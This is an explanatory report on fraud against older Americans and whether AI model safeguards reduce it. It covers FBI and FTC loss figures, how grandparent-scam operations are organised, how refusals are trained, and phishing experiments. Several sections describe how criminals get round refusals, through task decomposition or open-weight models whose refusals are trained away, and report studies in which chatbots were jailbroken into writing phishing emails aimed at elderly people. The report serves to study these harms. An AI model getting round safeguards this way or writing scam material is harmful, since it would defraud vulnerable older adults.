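# AI-assisted fraud against older adults, and whether model safeguards reduce it

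## What is elder fraud, and where does AI enter a scam?

Elder fraud is fraud against an older adult, meaning a person aged 60 or over, whether or not the criminal chose the victim for their age. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, reports to Congress every year on fraud against this group, and its *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) takes the age cutoff from the Social Security Act. Older adults reported losing more than $3 billion to fraud in 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*).

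Adjusting for population, the FTC found that older adults reported losing money to fraud at a lower rate than younger adults in 2024, and about 74% of their fraud reports involved no loss. The agency says older adults may be better at spotting scams, or may be more willing to report the ones that failed. The term "elder fraud" therefore shouldn't be read as implying failing judgment, though older adults do differ in how much they lose when a scam works and in which scams work on them.

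### The main scams

Investment scams take the most money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, from the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes how they work. A stranger makes contact by text message, social media, an advertisement or a dating app, then moves the conversation to a private messaging service and introduces the victim to supposed experts in cryptocurrency. The victim sends money to a fake trading platform, sees fake profits and sends more. When the victim tries to withdraw money, the scammers demand "taxes" and "fees", then disappear. The FBI attributes most of these scams to criminal groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficking victims to do the work. Many of these groups operate from scam compounds, guarded sites that the workers cannot freely leave.

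A tech support scam usually starts with a pop-up window or email that warns of a virus or an unexpected charge and gives a phone number to call. The FTC describes a case from December 2024 in which an older adult called a fake "Microsoft Help Desk", was told that someone had made an unauthorised transaction on their account, and wired $49,500 to the scammers. The victim reported it quickly enough for the bank to freeze the money. Older adults were five times as likely as younger people to report losing money to tech support scams.

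Government and bank impersonation scams rely on much the same fear. The caller tells victims that their savings are in danger and that they must move the money somewhere "safe". This may involve making a bank transfer, depositing cash at a Bitcoin machine, or handing over a parcel of gold. Many scammers now impersonate several institutions in a single scam, and some pretend to work for the FTC.

In a romance scam, the criminal courts the victim online under a false identity, often for months, before asking for money. A romance scam can also become an investment scam, when the supposed partner offers the victim a trading tip.

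The grandparent scam, which the FBI also calls a distress scam, is quicker. A caller claims to be a relative in trouble, typically a grandchild, who needs money at once. Voice cloning applies most directly to this scam. It uses a recording of a particular person to generate speech that sounds like them. American prosecutors have also described the scam in unusual detail, including the participants' job titles.

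### A grandparent scam from start to finish

Oscar Manuel Castanos Garcia oversaw call centres in the Dominican Republic that defrauded Americans. Investigators identified more than 400 victims, with an average age of 84, and over $5 million in losses. By July 2026 he and three others had pleaded guilty, according to *Operators of Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme Plead Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts). In a larger case, involving call centres around Montreal, the IRS's *25 Canadian nationals charged in Vermont* (2025) puts losses above $21 million. The Montreal details are allegations, as are some of the Dominican Republic details. The prosecutors' announcements don't mention AI in either case, so the two cases give a fair picture of what the scam requires when people do all the work.

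Scammers could already find targets cheaply, so a language model, the kind of program behind AI chatbots, saves them little money at this stage. The Montreal callers allegedly worked from spreadsheets that gave each person's age and household income, according to Michigan Public's *Dozens of Canadians are charged for scamming American grandparents* (2025). Brokers sell similar lists. According to the Justice Department's *Fraudster Who Sold Personal Information of Over 7 Million Elderly Americans*, Troy Murray of North Carolina sold the details of more than seven million older Americans to lottery scammers in Jamaica, usually charging $500 for 100 to 300 names, or roughly $1.70 to $5 a name. A language model can add family details to such a list by sifting public posts, which may make the later call more believable.

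Making contact took far more labour. According to *Thirteen Individuals Charged for Operating Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, Castanos Garcia's group allegedly equipped rooms with phones and computers and staffed them with English speakers. Each caller could hold only one conversation at a time. When Canadian police searched the Montreal call centres in June 2024, they allegedly caught more than a dozen people phoning older adults in Virginia. AI can directly replace people at this stage. A language model can write fluent English for a criminal who speaks none, and the FBI describes investment scammers using AI to quickly generate thousands of conversations, a different one for each target. A language model can also carry on a phone call when combined with a voice model, which produces speech.

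Then the victim had to believe the story. In the Dominican call centres, an "opener" rang first and played a grandchild who had been in an accident, then a "closer" played the grandchild's attorney. Managers supplied the scripts, and a running scoreboard showed which openers and closers had brought in money. The Montreal callers allegedly also told victims that a court "gag order" forbade them to tell anyone in the family, to stop them from making the phone call most likely to expose the lie.

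Without AI, a caller has to pass for a grandchild he has probably never heard speak. With a recording of the grandchild, a criminal can now use a voice model to imitate them, while a language model drafts the script and adapts it to the victim's replies. Still, human callers deceived hundreds of people without any reported help from such models. A cloned voice increases fraud only to the extent that it persuades people whom a human caller would not have convinced, or lets the criminal make calls he would not otherwise have had enough people to make.

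Demanding payment involves both persuasion and logistics. The closer named a sum and told the victim how to hand it over. The call centre often rang again, sometimes two or three more times, with a new reason to pay, such as a "mix up" or a pregnant woman losing her baby in the crash. A language model can keep producing such stories and make them consistent across calls. But the victim still had to get the cash, and members of the group sometimes ordered a rideshare car to take the victim to the bank for more. A bank teller who asks a question at that point can end the scam, even if the script was convincing.

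To collect the money, "runners" in the United States sent rideshare drivers, who did not know what they were carrying, to pick up packages of cash from victims' homes. The runners then deposited the cash in accounts nominally held by businesses or delivered it by hand to contacts in New York and elsewhere. One runner allegedly sent Castanos Garcia a photo of himself holding stacks of cash and said he had just delivered $189,250 to a money transmitter. A launderer, Gerardo Heriberto Nuñez Nuñez, allegedly kept 8 to 10 percent of the proceeds for getting them to the Dominican Republic, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Dominican National Extradited to The United States for Allegedly Laundering Proceeds*.

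Of the 13 people charged in that case, eight were runners or their recruiters, one was the launderer, and only four ran or managed call centres. These figures don't show everyone involved, since prosecutors charge the people they can identify and the ordinary callers are missing here. The charges still suggest that much of the operation lay outside the phone call. In charges over another Dominican operation, the Justice Department describes "dispatchers" inside the call centres, whose work began once a victim had agreed to hand over cash. In the Montreal case, the number of people charged reached 41 with the seven in the IRS's *Seven additional Canadian nationals charged in connection with nationwide multimillion-dollar “grandparent scam”* (2026).

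AI does little for this last step. A language model could draft the message that recruits a runner, but people still have to collect the envelope and control a bank account that will accept the deposit. If runners and accounts limit a gang, cheaper phone calls will bring it fewer extra victims than you would expect from the saving in labour.

That limit is weaker in scams where the victim sends the money electronically. Bank transfers and cryptocurrency accounted for the largest losses that older adults reported to the FTC in 2024, and neither requires a runner to visit the house. The criminals still need accounts to receive the money and a way to turn it into cash. But much of an investment or romance scam consists of weeks of patient conversation, which is the work a language model does most cheaply. On this reasoning, AI should help those scams more than it helps the grandparent scam,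 even though cloning a grandchild's voice gets more attention.

### Language models, refusals and open weights

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece. Its developer first trains it on a huge amount of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. This stage makes the model fluent in nearly every kind of writing, including the kinds scammers imitate. A model that can write a bank's real fraud alert can also write a fake one, because the two may differ only in the phone number.

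Refusals, in which a model declines to do what a user asks, come from later training. The developer gathers requests, including harmful ones, and trains the model on examples of suitable replies. People, or other models following written rules, then score the model's own answers, and further training adjusts its weights to make the kinds of answers that scored well more likely. If declining to write a fake bank alert scores well, the model becomes likely to decline similar requests.

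Training gives a model a tendency to refuse scam requests, but the model can still make mistakes. It has only the request and the surrounding conversation to judge by, and much scam writing looks innocent. A novelist may want a frightened grandson's phone call, a bank may want an urgent warning to its customers, and a charity that teaches older adults about fraud may want realistic examples of both. Training the model to refuse all such requests will turn away honest users, most of whom will never learn why, while training it to refuse only when the user announces a crime will stop only careless criminals. Developers have to choose a point between these extremes, and they do not all choose the same one.

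A model safeguard is anything an AI provider does to prevent misuse of its model, including refusals. Providers can also monitor how people use a model and ban the accounts of those who misuse it. Voice-cloning companies can run consent checks by asking users to show that the person whose voice they want to copy has agreed.

Which of these safeguards a provider can apply depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can look for patterns across requests, close an account, or quickly tighten the rules for everyone. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it privately and alter it. Its maker may have trained it to refuse just as a hosted model does, but whoever runs it can train it further, which may weaken or remove the refusals. The maker cannot monitor private use, close an account or recall copies that people have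 already downloaded. People have good reasons to want such models, including privacy and cost, and the great majority of those who download one have no interest in fraud.

### When does a safeguard reduce fraud?

Suppose a criminal asks a hosted model for a letter from a fake bank, and the model refuses. He may then write the letter himself, reuse an old one, turn to an open-weight model, or try task decomposition, splitting a harmful job into parts that each look harmless. If any of these gets him a letter that works as well, the refusal has delayed him but left the victim no safer. A safeguard reduces fraud only if it stops scams that would otherwise have succeeded, or makes them too difficult or expensive to attempt.

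Models can refuse many more scam requests than the number of frauds they prevent. As a hypothetical example, if models refused 1,000 requests for scam messages, criminals obtained 900 of those messages by other means, and one in 50 of the remaining 100 would have brought in money, the refusals would have prevented two frauds. The number would be higher if the 900 substitutes were less convincing than what the models would have written, and higher still if the extra effort led some criminals to abandon barely profitable schemes. It would be close to zero if the requests came from call-centre managers who already had scripts that worked.

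A high refusal rate in a laboratory test therefore shows how a model behaves, but not necessarily whether its refusals reduce fraud. That also depends on how much more effective or cheaper AI makes deceiving older adults, compared with criminals' earlier methods, and on how easily a criminal who is refused can find a substitute.

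## How much do older people lose, and how much of it involves AI?

Americans aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025 and reported losing $7.748 billion. The number of complaints rose 37% from 2024, and reported losses rose 59%. The FTC's total for the same age group and year is about $3 billion. Both agencies count only what people report. In the FBI complaints that mentioned AI, older adults reported losing $352.5 million.

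### What older adults reported to the FBI

The FBI's total averages $38,500 per complaint, but losses vary widely. About 6% of the older adults who complained, or 12,444 people, lost more than $100,000 each. Phishing was the most common complaint, with 48,064 reports and an average loss of about $1,600. Five other types of crime account for roughly four-fifths of the total losses.

| Type of crime, complainants aged 60+ | Complaints, 2025 | Losses, 2025 | Average loss | Change in losses from 2024 |
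|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | 16,926 | $3.52 billion | $208,000 | +92% |
| Tech support scams | 21,333 | $1.04 billion | $49,000 | +6% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | 10,188 | $584 million | $57,000 | +50% |
| Business email compromise | 4,566 | $568 million | $124,000 | +48% |
| Government impersonation | 8,628 | $413 million | $48,000 | +99% |

Investment scams accounted for 8% of older adults' complaints and 45% of their losses. Those losses grew by $2.9 billion in a single year, and investment scams made up about $1.7 billion of the increase.

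The total includes losses other than elder fraud. In business email compromise, a criminal poses by email as a supplier or an executive to redirect a payment. The FBI's count includes people over 60 who reported this crime on behalf of a business, so some of that $568 million came out of company accounts. The total also includes extortion and data breaches.

A larger error probably makes the figure for older adults too low. The FBI doesn't require people to give their age, and about 219,000 complaints in 2025, more than a fifth of the total, came without one. The roughly $4 billion in losses from those complaints isn't counted for any age group. Among complaints that included an age, older adults filed about a quarter and bore 46% of the losses.

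### What older adults reported to the FTC

The FTC sent its latest annual report on older consumers to Congress in October 2026. People who gave their age as 60 or over filed 469,597 fraud reports in 2025, and about 123,000 of those involved a loss, according to Rijo.

Almazora (2026) reports in *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says* that 6,769 older adults lost more than $100,000 each. They filed 6% of the loss reports but suffered 70% of the losses, roughly $310,000 per person. The rest lost less than $8,000 on average, and the median loss was about $900. For people aged 80 and over, the median was $2,000, the highest of any age group.

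The national total of fraud losses is a poor guide to how many people were hurt, which matters when judging any measure against fraud, including model safeguards. A measure could protect tens of thousands of older adults from losing a few hundred dollars each and leave the total almost unchanged, while one that stopped a few hundred investment scams could lower it visibly. Even a $900 loss can be serious for someone living on a pension.

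In the FTC's 2025 data, older adults were again less likely than younger adults to report losing any money, by 14% after adjusting for population, but more than twice as likely to report losing over $100,000. Wealth is part of the explanation, since a scammer can take that much only from someone who has it. Baby boomers, now aged roughly 62 to 80, hold about half of American wealth (Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*).

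Investment scams also top the FTC's ranking, with losses of $1.06 billion, up 42% in a year. Government impersonation follows at $448 million, business impersonation at $422 million and romance scams at $384 million. Almazora reports that scams that began on social media cost older adults $750 million, about 12 times the 2020 figure, and that more than half of that was lost to investment scams. Scams that began with a phone call cost less in total, but the median loss was higher, at $3,000 compared with $599 for social media.

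### Why the two totals differ

The FBI's total for older adults is more than two and a half times the FTC's. The FBI collects reports of internet-based crime, while the FTC covers consumer scams more broadly. AARP, the American membership organisation for people aged 50 and over, cites this difference to explain the gap, but broader coverage should give the FTC the larger total.

The FBI contributes some of its complaints to the FTC's database. The FTC counts them in its total losses for the whole population but not in its figures for older adults. A note in the FTC's report on 2024 losses explains that the two agencies use different age ranges (FTC, 2025). Fewer than half of the fraud reports in the FTC's 2025 data included an age.

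The FTC and the FBI roughly agree on how much Americans reported losing to investment scams in 2025, but differ mainly on how much of it they can assign to people over 60. In testimony to Congress, the FTC put losses for people of all ages at over $7.9 billion, close to the FBI's $8.6 billion. For older adults, the FTC's figure is $1.06 billion and the FBI's is $3.52 billion.

The FBI and the FTC also label scams differently. A fake Microsoft help desk, for instance, could count as tech support or as business impersonation. For 2024, the FBI recorded $982 million in older adults' losses to tech support scams, while the FTC recorded $159 million. Comparisons between the agencies are therefore less reliable for a single type of scam than for the total.

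Adding the two totals could count some losses twice, because the same person may report to both agencies and the FTC itself passed 680 high-loss reports to the FBI in 2025. The FBI's $7.7 billion is the better measure of reported losses for this report because it includes more of the very large ones. The FTC's data are more useful for understanding the ordinary victim.

### How much goes unreported

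Most victims don't report fraud to any agency. The FTC estimates that older adults actually lost as much as $119.5 billion in 2025. The low end of its range is $13.3 billion according to both Rijo and Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026), and $13.5 billion according to Novak, a small difference given the width of the range.

In its report on 2024, the FTC estimated that older adults lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion that year, and it explained its method. It divides reported losses by the share of losses it thinks people report. If people report 2% of losses, for instance, each reported dollar represents $50 in actual losses.

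The reporting rates come from Devesh Raval's *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2020). Raval took nine FTC fraud cases in which company records named the customers, then checked how many of those customers had complained. The share was 2% in cases where the average loss was under $1,000 and 6.7% in cases where it was higher. For the high estimate, the FTC applies the 2% rate to all losses under $1,000 and the 6.7% rate to larger ones. For the low estimate, it does the same but assumes that everyone who lost $10,000 or more reported it.

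Nearly the whole range depends on how much underreporting is assumed for losses of $10,000 or more. The two published totals for 2024 imply that older adults reported about $5.1 billion in losses of that size. This exceeds the FTC's figure of $2.4 billion for all losses older adults reported that year, because the calculation includes FBI complaints and a share of the reports that give no age. The low estimate counts the $5.1 billion once, while the high estimate multiplies it by 15, to more than $76 billion. Smaller losses, scaled up for underreporting, add about $5 billion to each estimate.

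Neither assumption is believable for large losses. None of Raval's nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, so his 6.7% comes from people who had lost far less than the people to whom the FTC applies it. Some people who lose their savings certainly tell nobody, out of shame or because they don't expect to get anything back, but someone who has lost $300,000 has much more reason to call the authorities than someone who has lost $2,000. If half of the large losses were reported to an agency, the same arithmetic would put older adults' losses in 2024 at about $15 billion. If a quarter were, it would give about $25 billion. These are illustrations, since nobody has measured the rate for large losses, but they show how much the headline figure of $81.5 billion depends on applying the 6.7% to them.

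Survey evidence doesn't settle how much older people lose. K. B. Anderson's *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (2021) found that 4.8% of surveyed victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private group that handles complaints about businesses. But the frauds in the surveys were mostly small, with a median loss of $100 in the 2017 survey.

FTC data suggest that agencies miss some serious losses among the oldest victims. In 2024, someone else, such as an adult child or a carer, filed about 16% of the reports for people aged 80 and over. The median loss in those reports was $6,000, compared with $1,650 for the age group as a whole. This may be because relatives step in when the loss is large. But a victim with a similar loss and nobody to file a report may never appear in the data.

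### The losses that mention AI

Older adults made 201,266 complaints to the FBI in 2025, of which 3,143 (about 1.6%) were "AI related". Those complaints involved $352.5 million in losses, about 4.5% of the total for older complainants. The average AI-related loss was about $112,000, nearly three times the average for all older complainants. Novak notes that the FTC's report has no data on AI scams.

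Across all ages, the FBI recorded 22,364 AI-related complaints and $893 million in losses. Older adults filed 14% of those complaints and suffered 39% of the losses. They mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.2% for complainants of all ages. This may be because criminals use AI less on older people, or because older people are less likely to suspect it.

Investment scams make up an even larger share of AI-related losses than of elder fraud losses as a whole. People of all ages lost $632 million to investment scams in which the complaint mentioned AI, about 71% of all AI-related losses. Business email compromise was second at $30 million, followed by tech support and romance scams at about $19 million each. According to the FBI, investment scammers use AI to generate conversations and to produce fake videos and voices of celebrities or chief executives who appear to endorse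 the investment.

The FBI reports losses of just over $5 million to distress scams, such as the grandparent scam, but does not make clear whether this covers all such scams or only those with a suspected cloned voice. The figure follows a description of voice cloning, in a passage on how criminals could use AI, which suggests the narrower reading. But the FBI refers only to losses "to distress scams", which could include scams that didn't involve AI.

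The narrower reading seems more likely. Losses in the Dominican case alone were about $5 million, and those in the Montreal case were allegedly several times larger, though both schemes ran for longer than a year. If the $5 million figure were meant to cover all distress scams in the country in 2025, the FBI would be missing most of the losses. It may be missing many anyway, because a victim who answers a landline and hands cash to a driver has little reason to think of reporting it to an internet crime centre.

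On either reading, the $632 million in recorded investment losses is about 125 times the recorded losses to cloned-voice distress scams. Even if a consent check at a voice-cloning company stopped all cloning of grandchildren's voices, almost all of the recorded AI-related losses could remain. The check would prevent more if it also stopped criminals from cloning the voices of celebrities and executives for investment scams, but the FBI doesn't separate those losses from the ones that began with a chat message.

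### Why the AI count may be too low or too high

The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if the "information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so a complaint can carry the label without evidence that a criminal used AI.

Victims have no good way to tell whether a scammer used AI. Messages from a language model aren't marked as such, and after three months of chatting with a stranger, the victim of a romance scam cannot know whether a person, a model or both wrote the replies. The better the AI works, the less likely the victim is to mention it. Scammers also use AI where victims never see it, for example to translate messages or sort through lists of targets. All of this would make the count too low, perhaps by a lot.

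The FBI says the gap between AI-related investment losses ($632 million) and all investment losses (more than $8 billion) demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be right, but the gap doesn't demonstrate it, because the same gap would appear if human workers ran most investment scams without AI.

Other errors would push the count up. A grandmother who hears her grandson's voice on the phone, and later learns it wasn't him, may conclude that criminals cloned it. She may be right, but a human caller can also pass for a grandchild, and publicity about AI scams makes people more likely to guess cloning. The definition would also include a fake investment platform that advertises an AI trading program, even if the fraud used no AI. That last error could be large because so much of the AI-related money is in investment scams, but nobody has published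 a check of the complaints that would show its size.

The published numbers are rough in other ways. The FBI lists 7,623 complaints that mention both AI and cryptocurrency, with losses of $659 million, in one table, but 8,712 complaints and $742 million in another. Its breakdown of AI complaints by type of crime accounts for about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints, though nearly 90% of the losses.

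Even if the FBI could correct all of this and identify every scam in which a criminal used AI, the result would overstate the harm that AI causes, because some of those scams would have worked anyway. As an invented example, suppose criminals used a language model in scams that accounted for half of older adults' $3.52 billion in investment losses, and a tenth of the losses from those scams would not have happened without it. AI would then have been involved in $1.76 billion of losses, five times the $352.5 million the FBI currently reports for all AI-related losses among older adults. It would have been responsible for $176 million, half the FBI's figure. The harm that AI causes could therefore be more or less than $352.5 million. The FBI's data do establish that thousands of older adults a year believe, or at least mention, that AI played some part in what happened to them, and that these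 people have usually lost a lot.

### What the trend since 2018 can and cannot show

Older adults' reported fraud losses were already climbing steeply before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or speech, began to spread quickly. A rise in losses after that date would not by itself show the effect of AI, even if nobody can count AI scams directly. Older adults reported losing nearly $400 million in 2018, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FTC Finds Fraud-Related Losses Up Among Older Consumers* (2019). The table compares the FTC's later figures for older adults, as Rijo gives them, with the FBI's totals for people of all ages.

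| Year | Losses reported to the FTC, aged 60+ | Change | Losses reported to the FBI, all ages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.6 billion | | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $1.0 billion | +67% | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $1.6 billion | +60% | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $1.9 billion | +19% | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $2.4 billion | +26% | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $3.0 billion | +25% | $20.9 billion | +26% |

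Older adults' losses in the FTC's data quadrupled between 2018 and 2022, and nearly half of the rise from 2018 to 2025 came in those four years. In both series, losses grew fastest before generative AI tools were widely available, and percentage growth has been slower since. Generative AI therefore did not set off the rise in elder fraud, and whatever did may still be driving losses up.

The FBI's figures for older adults alone fit that pattern less neatly. Losses from the types of crime it lists for 2023 add up to a little under $3.4 billion. Losses then rose to about $4.9 billion in 2024 and $7.7 billion in 2025, so growth sped up just as language models were becoming much more capable. Investment scams grew fastest in dollar terms, mainly because there were more victims. Complaints from older adults about these scams rose 79% in 2025, while the average loss rose only 7%. This is roughly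 what you would expect if AI allowed criminals to hold more conversations at once.

You would expect the same pattern if criminal groups had hired or trafficked more workers, bought more social media advertisements, or found it easier to move money. In the FTC's data, older adults' losses paid in cryptocurrency have grown more than 27-fold since 2020, and their losses by bank transfer more than tenfold. Easier payment would raise investment losses whether a person or a model wrote the messages.

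The FTC's data also suggest that total losses rose more from larger individual losses than from additional victims. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of older adults reporting a loss under $10,000 rose 39%, while the number reporting a loss over $100,000 rose 351%. Inland News Today reports that the volume of scams has increased with the use of AI. If AI mainly let criminals reach more people, though, small losses should have risen sharply too. AI might instead help criminals take more from each victim by keeping up a false friendship for longer. The totals are consistent with either explanation, and with one in which AI plays no part.

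Easier reporting can also raise recorded elder fraud without any increase in crime. M. Grosz and D. Raval, in *Hassle Costs and Consumer Voice* (2024), studied a redesign that made the FTC's reporting website easier to use. According to the FTC's summary, the redesign brought in substantially more reports and led more people to give their age, and older adults' share of reports rose more than any other group's. The same problem affects the FTC's estimates of unreported losses, because the agency calculates them by scaling up the reports.

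To measure AI's effect, researchers would have to compare older people targeted by AI-assisted scams with similar people targeted by conventional ones. National totals don't allow this comparison, since criminals everywhere gained access to the same tools at about the same time. The FBI's AI label doesn't help yet, because the bureau first recorded it in 2025. The 2026 figures will allow a first year-on-year comparison, but people have since heard much more about AI scams, so a rise in the count could mean only that more victims thought to mention AI.

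## Do AI-written messages deceive older people?

### Does age make people easier to deceive?

Older adults report losing money to fraud less often than younger adults, but the losses they report are larger. Neither pattern shows how easily they are deceived, because the number of complaints from an age group depends on how many scams reach it, how many succeed and how many victims tell an agency, and larger losses partly reflect greater wealth.

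The difference between older and younger adults also varies by type of scam. After adjusting for population, the FTC found that in 2024 older adults were nearly three times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to a prize or lottery scam. They were also 39% more likely to report losing money to a romance scam and 36% more likely to report losing it to government impersonation. But they were much less likely to report losses to online shopping fraud, job scams or investment scams, though investment scams cost them the most in total.

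Researchers have not reached a consensus on whether older adults fall victim to fraud more often, according to *Age differences in trust and fraud* (Yang, Zhang and Yu, 2024). In a 2026 AARP survey of 1,696 American adults, 41% of people aged 50 and over said they had been victims of fraud, compared with 35% of those aged 18 to 49. This six-point gap is weak evidence that older people are easier to fool, because they have had more years in which to encounter scammers.

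Experiments provide better evidence because researchers can send everyone the same number of fake scams. Most use phishing messages, which are deceptive messages meant to make the reader click, pay or reveal information. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to one person.

For *Susceptibility to Spear-Phishing Emails* (2019), Lin and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 100 younger and 58 older people every day for 21 days, without telling them. A browser plug-in recorded their clicks. The emails fooled 43% of participants, and older women were the most susceptible group. Younger participants became less susceptible as the study went on, while older participants did not. *Age-Related Vulnerabilities to Social-Engineering Attacks*, a poster on the same experiment by Oliveira, Rocha and colleagues, reports that the older group was aged 62 to 89 and 43% female. The finding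 about older women therefore rests on about 25 people.

In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age* (2024), Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues ran a similar test on 182 people aged 18 to 90, sending each of them 60 fake phishing emails over 30 days. The researchers scored people on whether they ever opened an email, clicked a link, or entered information on the linked page. Scores rose with age, even after the researchers accounted for education, income and computer knowledge. In a separate laboratory test, older participants were also worse at telling phishing emails from safe ones.

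Susceptibility was highest among older people who had both weaker working memory and APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. This result needs to be replicated, because only 46 participants carried the variant and only working memory, of the seven mental abilities the researchers measured, showed the pattern. Everyone over 55 had passed a screening test for normal cognition, so dementia is unlikely to explain the overall link with age.

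Other studies have had different results. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite one laboratory study in which older people detected more phishing emails than younger people did, and another in which younger people were more vulnerable to fake websites. Most earlier research found no effect of age, according to *It's the deceiver and the receiver* (2018), but much of it used university students, whose ages vary too little to show one. *A review of organization-oriented phishing research* (2024) gives a possible reason for the conflicting results: younger people may be more susceptible at the early stages of an attack, such as opening an email, and older people at later ones, such as visiting the phishing site.

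The experiments that sent emails to people's own inboxes deserve more weight than the laboratory tests, because people asked to look for phishing are already on guard and real victims usually aren't. The inbox experiments suggest that older people are, on average, somewhat easier to deceive by email, but they don't show that most are easy to deceive.

### A fake government agency contacts 644 older people

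Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, staged a much fuller scam. They invented a "US Retirement Protection Task Force" and used it to contact 644 people in the Chicago area, with an average age of almost 86. Letters, emails and phone calls warned of unusual activity on a file linked to their Social Security and Medicare benefits. The callers were human, and the experiment took place in late 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

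Of the participants, 68.5% neither answered the calls nor rang the number in the letter. Another 15.1% spoke to an agent but were suspicious and gave no information. The remaining 16.4% (106 people) went along with the agent. Nearly three-quarters of those 106 gave personal information, a compliance rate (the share of people who do what a scammer asks) of about 12% of everyone contacted. Close to 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

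Not answering the phone protected far more people than scepticism did. Just over half of the 203 people who spoke to an agent went along with the story, as did 12 of the 17 who rang the number themselves.

The people who went along were no older, on average, than the people who didn't. They were less aware of scams and knew less about finance than the people who had been suspicious. About 14% of them had dementia, so most of their families would not have had a diagnosis as a warning. The experiment included no younger adults, so it cannot show whether they would have done better.

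Email was much less effective than the phone. The researchers emailed 223 participants messages written without a language model. Of the 223, 143 opened a message and eight (3.6%) clicked the link.

### The trial with 108 older volunteers

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested AI-written emails on older people and separately tested whether models refuse to write them. Working with Reuters, they recruited 108 volunteers from a seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in northern California. The volunteers agreed to join a study of email behaviour, and each received one to three messages containing a link. Anyone who clicked reached a page that explained the study.

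Twelve volunteers, or 11%, clicked. With so few volunteers, the rate among similar people could plausibly be from about 6% to 18% (the 95% confidence interval). The researchers sent 268 emails, and 4.5% of them drew a click.

| Chatbot that wrote the email | Emails sent | Clicks | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 91 | 8 | 8.8% | 5–16% |
| Grok (xAI) | 83 | 3 | 3.6% | 1–10% |
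| Claude (Anthropic) | 22 | 1 | 4.5% | 1–22% |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0–9% |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 33 | 0 | 0% | 0–10% |

The intervals, calculated from the published counts, overlap too much to rank the models. ChatGPT's emails drew no clicks, but there were only 33 of them, so its true click rate could be as high as the rate measured for Meta AI. The emails in this breakdown add up to 269, one more than the paper's total, but the difference is too small to affect the results.

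According to the Reuters account of the trial, which Carrier Management republished, the trial wasn't designed to compare chatbots. Reporters generated several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive, so each of the five chatbots had fewer than two on average. The emails also differed in what they offered. One of the Meta AI emails that drew clicks promised savings on groceries and household services. It may have drawn clicks because Meta AI wrote it unusually well, or because older people like discounts and would have clicked on the same offer from any chatbot.

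Picking the best emails probably raised the click rate. Criminals can do the same, so this doesn't make the trial unrealistic, but the 11% applies to selected messages, not a chatbot's first drafts. Heiding and Lermen think volunteers clicked less because they knew they were in a study about email and received several messages within a few days, which may have made them cautious. Knowing about the study could also have made some volunteers click more, since they had reason to expect unfamiliar emails and assume they were safe.

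The Reuters article compares the 11% with a 5.8% success rate for millions of simulated scam emails that clients of Proofpoint, a cybersecurity company, sent to their own employees. The 11% is a share of people and the 5.8% is a share of emails, so the comparison doesn't show that the older volunteers were about twice as easy to deceive. The share of emails that succeeded with the volunteers was 4.5%, slightly lower than for the employees. This doesn't show that older people are harder to deceive either, because the two groups received different emails.

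The trial's most serious limitation is that none of the volunteers received human-written emails. If half of them had received messages written by real scammers, the difference in clicks would have given some idea of what AI added. The trial shows that AI-written emails can deceive older people, but human-written emails can too. The difference between the 11% in this trial and the 3.6% in the Chicago experiment should not be attributed to AI, because the Chicago participants were very old, many had limited internet access, and they received a warning from an unknown agency instead of an offer.

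The trial also counted only people who clicked. It could not measure how many would have gone on to enter their card details, or how often a bank would have blocked the payment. One volunteer who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, could not explain why he had done it. "I don't really need a discount," he told Reuters. The previous Christmas, he had entered his card details in a real scam to pay a fake delivery fee, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

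### AI against human experts

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues compared AI with people in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026). They randomly assigned 101 participants to four groups of about 25 and sent each person one kind of email.

The control group received an ordinary spam email, which the researchers had toned down until email programs accepted it, and 12% clicked. Human experts wrote the email for another group, and 54% clicked. For a third group, an AI system searched the web for information about each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, used it to write a personal email. In this group, too, 54% clicked. When the researchers could correct the AI system's work before sending it, 56% clicked.

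The participants were not a sample of older adults. The researchers recruited them with flyers on and around university campuses and through university mailing lists, and described them as students or affiliates. They reported participants' fields of work or study but not their ages. The experts' email suited this audience because it appeared to come from an esteemed researcher offering a limited number of places on a project. A retired person would have little reason to click on it. The gap between 54% here and 11% in California is therefore not evidence of whether students or older people are easier to deceive.

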